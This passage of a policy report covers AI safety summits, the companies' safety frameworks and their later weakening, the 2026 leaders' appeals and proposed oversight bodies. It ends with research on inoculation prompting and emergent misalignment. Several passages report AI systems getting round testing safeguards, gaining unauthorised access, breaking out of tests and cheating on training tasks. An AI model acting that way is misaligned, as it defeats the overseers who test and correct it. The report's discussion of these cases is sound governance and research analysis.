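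In Seoul, leaders treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal goals. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only ten countries and the EU. A larger group of ministers was more specific about the dangers. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they recognised that a frontier model might become able "to evade human oversight". China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

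The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit. According to IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, had set out five tracks for it, with safety mainly under the one on trust. President Macron used the summit to announce 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI. In his speech, US Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement, for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security.

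India's AI Impact Summit focused on development and wider access to AI. The United States signed the declaration this time, although its delegation had told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. Signing required no concessions because the declaration was entirely voluntary.

The summit declarations gained signatories as they became less demanding. The hosts' interests explain part of the shift, since France wanted data centres and India wanted AI for farmers and clinics. But the American government also changed in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and a British or Korean host would have faced the same objections from Vance. The United States would probably not have signed a safety text as pointed as Bletchley's, whoever drafted it.

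### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of what a summit can get from developers, because the companies promised to do something specific by a fixed date. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen companies, including the US companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, China's Zhipu and France's Mistral.

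Each company undertook to publish a *safety framework*, a policy for handling severe risks, by the summit in France. The framework had to cover four steps:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
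4. Say what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

On paper, these promises apply earlier in a model's development than almost any foreign law does, because the fourth would require a company to stop work on a model while still developing it.

The promises have gaps. Each company sets its own thresholds. It can withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society, and it can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The text also favours *home governments*, those of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Companies should take input from these governments on thresholds as appropriate, and should share details they can't publish with "trusted actors", including home governments. Most frontier developers are headquartered in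 the United States. Britain and South Korea obtained the promises, but the text gives neither country any particular right to check whether an American company has kept them.

### Which companies published a framework

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* found only four companies with a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an American coding start-up. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released a draft as the Paris summit opened.

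The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment and gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The press release doesn't give the number that had published by then. But six of the original sixteen still had no qualifying framework in December 2025, so about ten had probably published something by the Paris deadline, counting xAI's draft.

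The December figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By then four more companies had joined the commitments, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated). A companion page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had complied, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes.

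Two of the absentees, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral, still had no published framework by 3 June 2026, according to evidence collected for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral is the leading AI company in France, which hosted the deadline summit. It has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories must give the AI Office a framework, so it may have one that isn't public.

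### How reviewers graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed review. It scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if the company meets the highest standard, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

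The reviewers deliberately set a high bar, so low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The reviewers judged the companies' documents, not their conduct. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, instead had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six categories, one of which was safety frameworks. The experts based their grades on policies, research and other evidence.

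| Company | First framework | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | C- |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None published | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral | None published | Not scored | F |
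| Alibaba (did not sign in Seoul) | None published | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek (did not sign in Seoul) | None published | Not scored | F |

The two signatories without a framework got the same pair of grades as the two companies that never signed, so signing alone seems to have made no difference to the experts' assessment.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need. That may be fair for some of the 37 indicators, but a company that releases open weights can still publish a framework.

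The companies' frameworks are weakest on the most demanding parts of the Seoul text. Companies had agreed that outsiders, or at least someone, "should" be able to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it will tolerate, because most use words like "severe" without defining them. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks shows the same problem with halting. Nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development, but only six do both.

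Companies have not obviously done better at keeping promises to a more powerful government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House, and the average was 53%. The percentages aren't comparable with those for the frameworks, because the rubric is different and covers what companies disclose about their conduct. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, though some may keep their security measures secret.

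### What the companies later weakened

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Google's second version set a threshold for models that speed up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The third version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also lets Google justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. xAI's February draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but the August version says only that the company "may" give such experts unredacted documents. The August version also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

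Anthropic made the largest change. Its earlier policy required it to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without that requirement (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

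*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, responds that the pledge had never been as firm as people thought. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is accurate, since Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in the previous version under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if its competitors had none as strong. But it also means that the pause in the highest-graded framework applied only as long as competitors had similar safeguards.

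It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The companies reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning, which Google and xAI did not provide. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds has no exception for competition. The promise was never a strong constraint, because Anthropic sets its own thresholds and decides which safeguards are adequate. It can probably still claim to comply even after removing the pause.

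The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies have kept the easier commitment, to have a framework and update it, but retreated from the harder one, to pause. Pausing together might disadvantage each company less than pausing alone, but the Seoul text contains separate promises from sixteen companies and no mechanism for acting together.

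### What the companies would have done anyway

Three of the best-known frameworks predate the Seoul summit. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, Anthropic (2023) released its policy in September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the summit, so it may have timed the release to coincide. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need the Seoul commitments to write their frameworks, but earlier summit diplomacy may have had some effect, since the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

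The other nine frameworks came after the Seoul summit, and their timing is the best evidence that the summit mattered. Five large or well-funded companies from three countries published within ten days of each other, just before a deadline they had accepted nine months earlier. They had no other obvious reason to publish then, though some might eventually have written a framework anyway. Meta and xAI are the most important cases because they train models near the frontier.

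The nine frameworks published after the summit are weaker than the three that predate it, averaging 16% against 29% in Stelling and colleagues' scoring. Experience may explain some of this difference, because the early companies had revised their frameworks before the scoring. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a deadline can get companies to publish policies they don't want.

From 2025, legal requirements explain new frameworks better than the Seoul commitments do. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a framework, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to these approaching legal deadlines. The Seoul commitments may have made legislation easier to pass, since a company that had publicly promised a framework could hardly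 tell legislators that writing one was impossible. But California had its own advocates for legislation, and the idea of frameworks was already circulating. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

All of this concerns documents. No public evidence shows that a company halted or retrained a model because of what it signed in Seoul.

### The case against summits

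Critics say summits reward announcements, because a company gets favourable coverage on the day it signs and its promises are checked months later, if at all. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project wants governments and civil society to ensure that companies don't keep the reputational benefit of promises they fail to honour. Campaigners and researchers have done most of the published grading, but they have no power to demand documents. A host could do more with little effort by inviting each signatory to report on its promises from the stage, but that would embarrass guests whose attendance makes the summit a success.

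The early summits also left out most of the world. Fewer than thirty countries signed the declaration at Bletchley, and the leaders' declaration in Seoul had eleven signatories. Countries that will use frontier models but have no part in making them had no say in which risks counted as severe. The New Delhi summit did much to correct this, but the trade-off was a text with little for developers to comply with. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models, never signed the company commitments.

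The biggest weakness of the summit series is that the host keeps changing. The series has no permanent secretariat, and each government starts again with its own theme. The commitments companies made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit, but France had campaigned for investment and had little reason to spend its summit on the shortcomings of Mistral, Meta and xAI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, records calls to make the series more institutional, so that it has a clearer agenda and lasting effects.

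Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, better organisation won't make summits produce binding rules, but it could leave governments with something ready to use when a crisis comes.

### Institutions that came out of the summits

Defenders of the summits point to the institutions they produced. CSIS notes that the British and American governments announced their safety institutes at Bletchley. That summit also set up the expert panel whose work became the International AI Safety Report. The panel published its interim report for the opening of the Seoul summit and its full report shortly before the Paris summit, so the summit deadlines got results from scientists as well as companies.

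This reply is convincing about when the institutes were created, but less so about whether they would have existed without the summit. Britain already had a funded and staffed government taskforce on frontier AI before Bletchley, and the summit mostly made it permanent and gave it an international role. The American institute came from a White House that was issuing a large executive order on AI the same week. Both countries would probably have built something similar within a year or two anyway. The scientific report is a better example of the summit's influence, because no single government could have given it the same standing, and only a meeting that included both the United States and China could easily have commissioned it.

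The British institute kept testing models after the summit agenda that produced it shifted to investment in Paris, and after the government renamed it in February 2025 to stress security. The American institute lost more of its original purpose when the Trump administration renamed it later that year and gave it a brief focused on standards and innovation. A summit can lead to the creation of such an institute, but its budget and mission then depend on the government that funds it.

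### Plans for Geneva

President Guy Parmelin confirmed in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, next to the ITU's annual AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is leading the preparations.

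Safety returns to the agenda as part of one of the summit's two priorities, the trustworthy and safe use of AI. The other is prosperity. The Swiss government also wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, which would address the complaint about changing hosts more directly than any declaration. Switzerland has no frontier developer to protect and has said that sponsors will get no undue influence over the event, so it is well placed to ask the Seoul signatories to account for their promises, but it has not announced any plan to do so. Any new deadline that companies accept in Geneva would probably fall at the next summit, in 2028 in the United Arab Emirates, which depends on its partnership with American developers for access to advanced models.

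## The leaders' appeals of 2026 and the proposed international institution

Two groups of leaders issued appeals about frontier models in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for the Geneva summit. Norway and Finland started the first in September. Twenty-two political leaders supported it, but it was not meant for companies to sign. France hosted the second in November, which ten companies but only six governments signed.

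### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands:

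1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
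3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The demand is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders address it to companies. Only governments can make testing compulsory, and the leaders don't explicitly ask them to in the second demand.

The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eight of the countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act lets developers do their own testing. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, therefore signed a demand for independent evaluation that goes further than the law she enforces. The other twelve countries include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

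The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Russia didn't either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed. Also missing were Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, which LaForge and Orr named as possible members of a market bloc with common safety requirements. The Call remains open to other leaders.

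The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). But Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call in September and the American-led San Francisco Declaration eight weeks later. Signing the Call evidently didn't disqualify them as American partners, perhaps because it commits nobody to anything the United States would need to stop.

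### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They say they are building on efforts including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control. They also make three commitments of their own, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in detail.

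- *Evaluation.* Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, using the work of the International Network of national AI institutes. They will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to loss of control. They will publish results that aren't sensitive in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.
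- *Responsibility.* Developers of advanced models will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to shut them down and strengthen their own internal oversight. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
- *Information sharing.* The signatories will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

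The public repository could be the most useful of these for countries that can't test frontier models themselves. As Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* explains, a standard format would make it possible to compare models, which is hard now because companies write warnings in their own terms. A health ministry in a small country could look up how a model performed before buying it. The repository's usefulness would depend heavily on who decides which results are too sensitive to publish, since a developer would have a reason to withhold its worst ones.

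### Who signed in Paris

Reports differ on the number of companies because some count signatories and others count attendees. The Canadian prime minister's office listed ten signatories, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives the number of companies that took part in the meeting, which was seven, so at least three companies signed without attending.

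The six governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News also counts Japan, which isn't on the Canadian list, perhaps because Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the meeting. Four civil society groups also signed, including SaferAI, whose researchers graded the companies' safety frameworks, and LawZero, the non-profit of the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

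Anthropic and OpenAI are the only signatories whose models were at the top of the capability index in late 2026. Several of the others don't compete there. Hugging Face, for example, mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia makes video software. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had signed the Seoul commitments (FE News, *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*). A general dislike of voluntary promises probably doesn't explain Google's absence, since Google also signed the EU's Code of Practice. It more likely explains the absence of Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

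The American and Chinese governments did not sign either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion without signing. His presence suggests that the US government wants to follow such talks even when it refuses to sign the resulting agreement.

### The two texts compared

| | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
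|---|---|---|
| Signatories at launch | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups |
| Testing | Companies should test before release and use independent evaluators | Developers will let independent experts evaluate their models; non-sensitive results go into a public repository |
| Incident reporting | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | All signatories will improve warnings and reports, and study a dedicated mechanism |
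| Verification | UN members should explore an institution that can enable it | Named as an area that needs immediate results; independent evaluation comes closest to a method |
| Deadlines | None | None announced |
| Penalties | None | None announced |

The Call for Control, which the leaders issued in September, mostly sets out what other people should do, while the November signatories make promises about their own conduct. OpenAI, for example, has promised to let outside experts examine its models, so a journalist can ask which experts examined the latest one. Nobody can use the Call for Control to hold OpenAI to account in this way.

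The Paris Call drops some of the September demands in return. ABC Color's account of the testing commitment does not mention a requirement to evaluate models before release, and an evaluation that begins after release can't prevent the first misuse. The Call also reduces the proposal for an international institution to a study of a mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

The Paris Call's most serious omission may be a deadline, which would have been easy to include. The text calls for "immediate results", but Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable. A deadline matters because several companies published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul only days before they were due. The November signatories could have asked each company to submit its first results to the repository by the Geneva summit in June 2027.

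### Why only six governments signed

Five of the six governments had already signed the Call for Control, so France was the only newcomer. Fifteen countries and the Commission had signed the Call but didn't sign the later text. Much of the difference comes from attendance, since most of the September signatories weren't in the meeting that agreed the later text. ABC Color names eight foreign countries whose leaders took part. Five of them signed, and Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone didn't. The list also includes the UN and the OECD, but no EU representative.

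The Paris Call's content may also have put some governments off. It asks them to clarify liability and protect whistleblowers, which in most countries means work for several ministries and perhaps new legislation, whereas a leader could sign the Call for Control without changing anything at home. Takaichi said after the meeting that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Japan has relied on guidelines rather than binding rules, so it would have had reason to hesitate over a common framework.

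Neither explanation is certain, and countries can still sign both texts. If Germany, Singapore and Australia join the Paris Call in the next few months, the guest list was probably the main obstacle.

### The objection that the Paris Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so a developer can let experts evaluate a model, publish their findings and release the model however bad the results are.

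Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a related objection to Global News. He had no problem with the declaration's content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

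The record of the Seoul commitments supports Martin-Bariteau only in part. The companies mostly kept their promise to publish a document but retreated from their promise to pause. If the same happens again, the Paris signatories will publish more about their models and submit them to more outside tests, but they won't hold back a product they want to sell. That would be a modest gain, and some of it would have come anyway, because Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already promised much of it by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Sixteen companies had also made joint safety promises in Seoul, so the French presidency's claim that the declaration brings together such company commitments for the first time needs qualifying.

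Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, is the most important company to monitor. It has now promised the French president, who champions it, that it will disclose its models' known risks. If it doesn't, the French government will have to decide whether to embarrass a national favourite. Canada's government could face the same choice over Cohere, into which it is putting $1.6 billion, according to Global News.

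### The institution that the leaders proposed

The third demand of the Call for Control is one sentence long. Hindustan Times notes that it doesn't create a UN agency, define the thresholds or set up compulsory testing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, but governments would have to negotiate everything in it.

Of the proposed institution's three functions, setting standards is the easiest, because experts can write a standard without anyone's permission, and companies or parliaments can then adopt it. Verification is the hardest, because only the developer or its home government can give the access needed to check a company's claims about an unreleased model.

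The third function, convening states, is in between. It would need a sequence of steps:

1. Governments agree on a threshold, for example that a model can carry out a damaging cyberattack with little human help.
2. A developer or an outside tester finds that a model has crossed it.
3. That person or organisation tells the institution.
4. The institution calls a meeting, and the governments decide what to do.

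Even the first step is difficult. Thresholds based on computing power, like those in European and Californian law, miss some capable models. If the institution relied instead on the capability thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, a company could avoid a meeting by rewording its policy.

The second and third steps depend on candour. Early warning would be most valuable while a model is still inside the company, when outsiders know least about it. A meeting without the developer's home government could exchange information and coordinate defences, but it could not stop the model.

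### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

The UN already has two bodies on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. Governments and others use the dialogue to compare their approaches, and the Assembly set the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

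Neither body can do what the leaders want the new institution to do. The panel can report that models are becoming dangerous, but it has no right to inspect them. The dialogue meets on a fixed schedule, regardless of what models can do.

They could still be a starting point. The panel could propose thresholds, and its advice might be easier to accept than a list drawn up by Norway and Finland. The General Assembly can also create a new body by majority vote, and no country has a veto there. But the Assembly can't oblige the United States or China to admit inspectors.

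### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can do

The obvious model for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, a country without nuclear weapons makes a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors visit the sites, take measurements and install seals and cameras, then compare the results with the country's accounts. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit places where the government has declared no material.

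If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency can't force its way into a site. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

An AI agency would have less to measure than the IAEA does. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, and its inspectors notice if that much disappears. But someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre to learn how much computing power a developer has, but they would still need to test the model to learn what it can do.

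The bigger difference is who must accept inspection. IAEA safeguards fall mainly on countries that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian facilities the agency may inspect. For frontier AI, the countries without the technology would be asking the countries that have it to accept inspection. The nuclear treaty also promised its non-nuclear members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The signatories of the Call for Control haven't offered the United States or China anything comparable, and Washington already partly controls the assets it would miss most.

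Enforcement would have the same problem. The five recognised nuclear powers are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States and China could each veto any sanction against its own developers. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's procedure would be most effective against countries that have no frontier models.

Incident reporting is a better fit. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September countries had adopted a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The convention, administered through the IAEA, came into force in October. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed, though they were rivals.

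AI incidents can be harder for outsiders to detect than nuclear accidents, so reporting duties for AI would need a way to catch companies that keep quiet, such as the whistleblower channels in the Paris Call. A Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, so governments could see that they couldn't keep such accidents secret for long. An AI agent that breaks out of a test leaves traces only in the systems it reaches, and the people affected may not recognise them. Even the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

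### Carney's stability board and the G20

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested something closer to financial regulation. In September he called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 after the banking crisis, and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. The board has no treaty and can't compel anyone. It identifies weaknesses, agrees standards and reviews how members apply them, while national regulators implement the standards.

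This would be much quicker to create than an inspectorate. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the treaty that put most countries under full safeguards took another 17 years. Governments also wouldn't have to submit to foreign inspectors. But the financial board works because its members already regulate their banks. The EU's AI Act binds AI developers, but the Call's signatories outside the EU have very few binding rules for developers, so an AI board would have little enforcement to coordinate beyond the EU's.

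Canada may not lead the effort either. Karadeglija reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had met foreign counterparts about the idea, but pointed to domestic legislation when reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leading role.

Britain will have the next good opportunity when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he wanted to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country can block a text. Britain signed neither of the autumn's appeals, which could make it a more acceptable host to the Trump administration but also leaves it less committed to what the appeals asked for.

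### Going ahead without Washington and Beijing

BetaKit questions how effective the Paris commitments can be without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Chatham House has argued that rapid progress on global governance may have to wait for a crisis, and the convention adopted after Chernobyl fits that view. On this account, the appeals will achieve little until American or Chinese leaders change their minds, whatever other governments do.

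Supporters of acting first can point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Canada and Norway helped lead and which the United States, China and Russia did not join. This precedent is weaker than it looks because each country that joined could reduce the number of mines in the world by destroying its own. Countries without frontier developers have no frontier models to give up, so an agreement among themselves would not change those models unless they also set conditions for selling them.

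The ban on nuclear tests is a better precedent, because governments built the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Countries adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. A preparatory organisation nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

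The two absent powers had at least signed that treaty, and Washington helped pay for the network. Seismic waves also cross borders, where foreign governments can record them, whereas a model in a developer's data centre gives off no signal that they can record. An AI institution founded without the United States and China could examine open-weight models and the versions of closed models that any customer can buy. It would learn most about Chinese open-weight models and least about unreleased American models, which worried the leaders most in September.

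It could also prepare for a time when one of the two governments wants an agreement. Officials could settle on thresholds, a standard form for reporting incidents and a list of evaluators that several countries trust. After Chernobyl, governments needed about five months to agree on a reporting convention, but they already had an agency with staff and a place to meet. If governments had to start from nothing after an AI accident, they would probably still be negotiating when the next generation of models was released.

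## Publishing safety research

A scientist in Montreal or Singapore can publish a better way to train or test a model without asking Washington, Beijing or a developer for permission. The publication can then change what a developer does by one of three routes:

1. It supplies a method that the developer adopts.
2. It establishes a fact, such as how easily users can remove a safeguard, and governments or customers act on it.
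3. It helps researchers, companies and officials agree on which problems come first and what to call them.

All three kinds of research need skilled people. Developing a method also takes computing power and enough access to a model to retrain it. Discovering something new about a frontier model requires access to that model. Reviewing other people's findings mostly requires authors whom governments trust.

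Safety research also needs readers inside AI companies. At an Ottawa meeting that BetaKit attended, one policy advocate said that staff at several frontier developers were "very concerned" about the speed of development and wanted middle powers to act. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do help pay for outside safety research.

Research can help even when developers ignore it at first. In the earlier bargaining example, a safety duty cost the developer 300, so six countries had to threaten to close their markets. If a published method cut that cost to 100, the threat would need only two countries.

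### A method that developers can adopt

Frontier developers use some methods from universities. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, a simple way to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used the method for its Llama 3 models. But Stanford is in the United States, and examples from countries without frontier models are harder to find.

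The best candidate is *inoculation prompting*. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, often teaches a model an unwanted habit along with the intended skill. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to teach the skill without the habit. They add a short instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, train the model as usual, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

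In one test, researchers rewrote the answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour.

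The method also worked on *emergent misalignment*, a more serious problem in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile to people in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, although the models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

The researchers worked at University College London, McGill University in Montreal, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. They needed no special access because they used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers and repeated some experiments on open-weight Qwen models.

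Anthropic said in November 2025, when it published a study of models that cheat on their training tasks, that it had been using inoculation prompting to train Claude. This does not show that it got the method from the outside group, Tan and colleagues. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic staff and members of the company's fellowship programme, published a parallel paper on the technique in October 2025, the same month as Tan and colleagues. The two groups coordinated the release, and Tan's group had proposed the name, according to an online announcement also called *Inoculation prompting*. The name is therefore the only thing Anthropic clearly took from outside. The results from Tan's group may have made the company more confident in the technique, but nobody has documented this.

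Later work has found weaknesses in inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. That matters because Wichers and colleagues had found that instructions work better when they bring out the behaviour more strongly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues had seen a sign of this, since telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it misbehave broadly.

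### The International AI Safety Report

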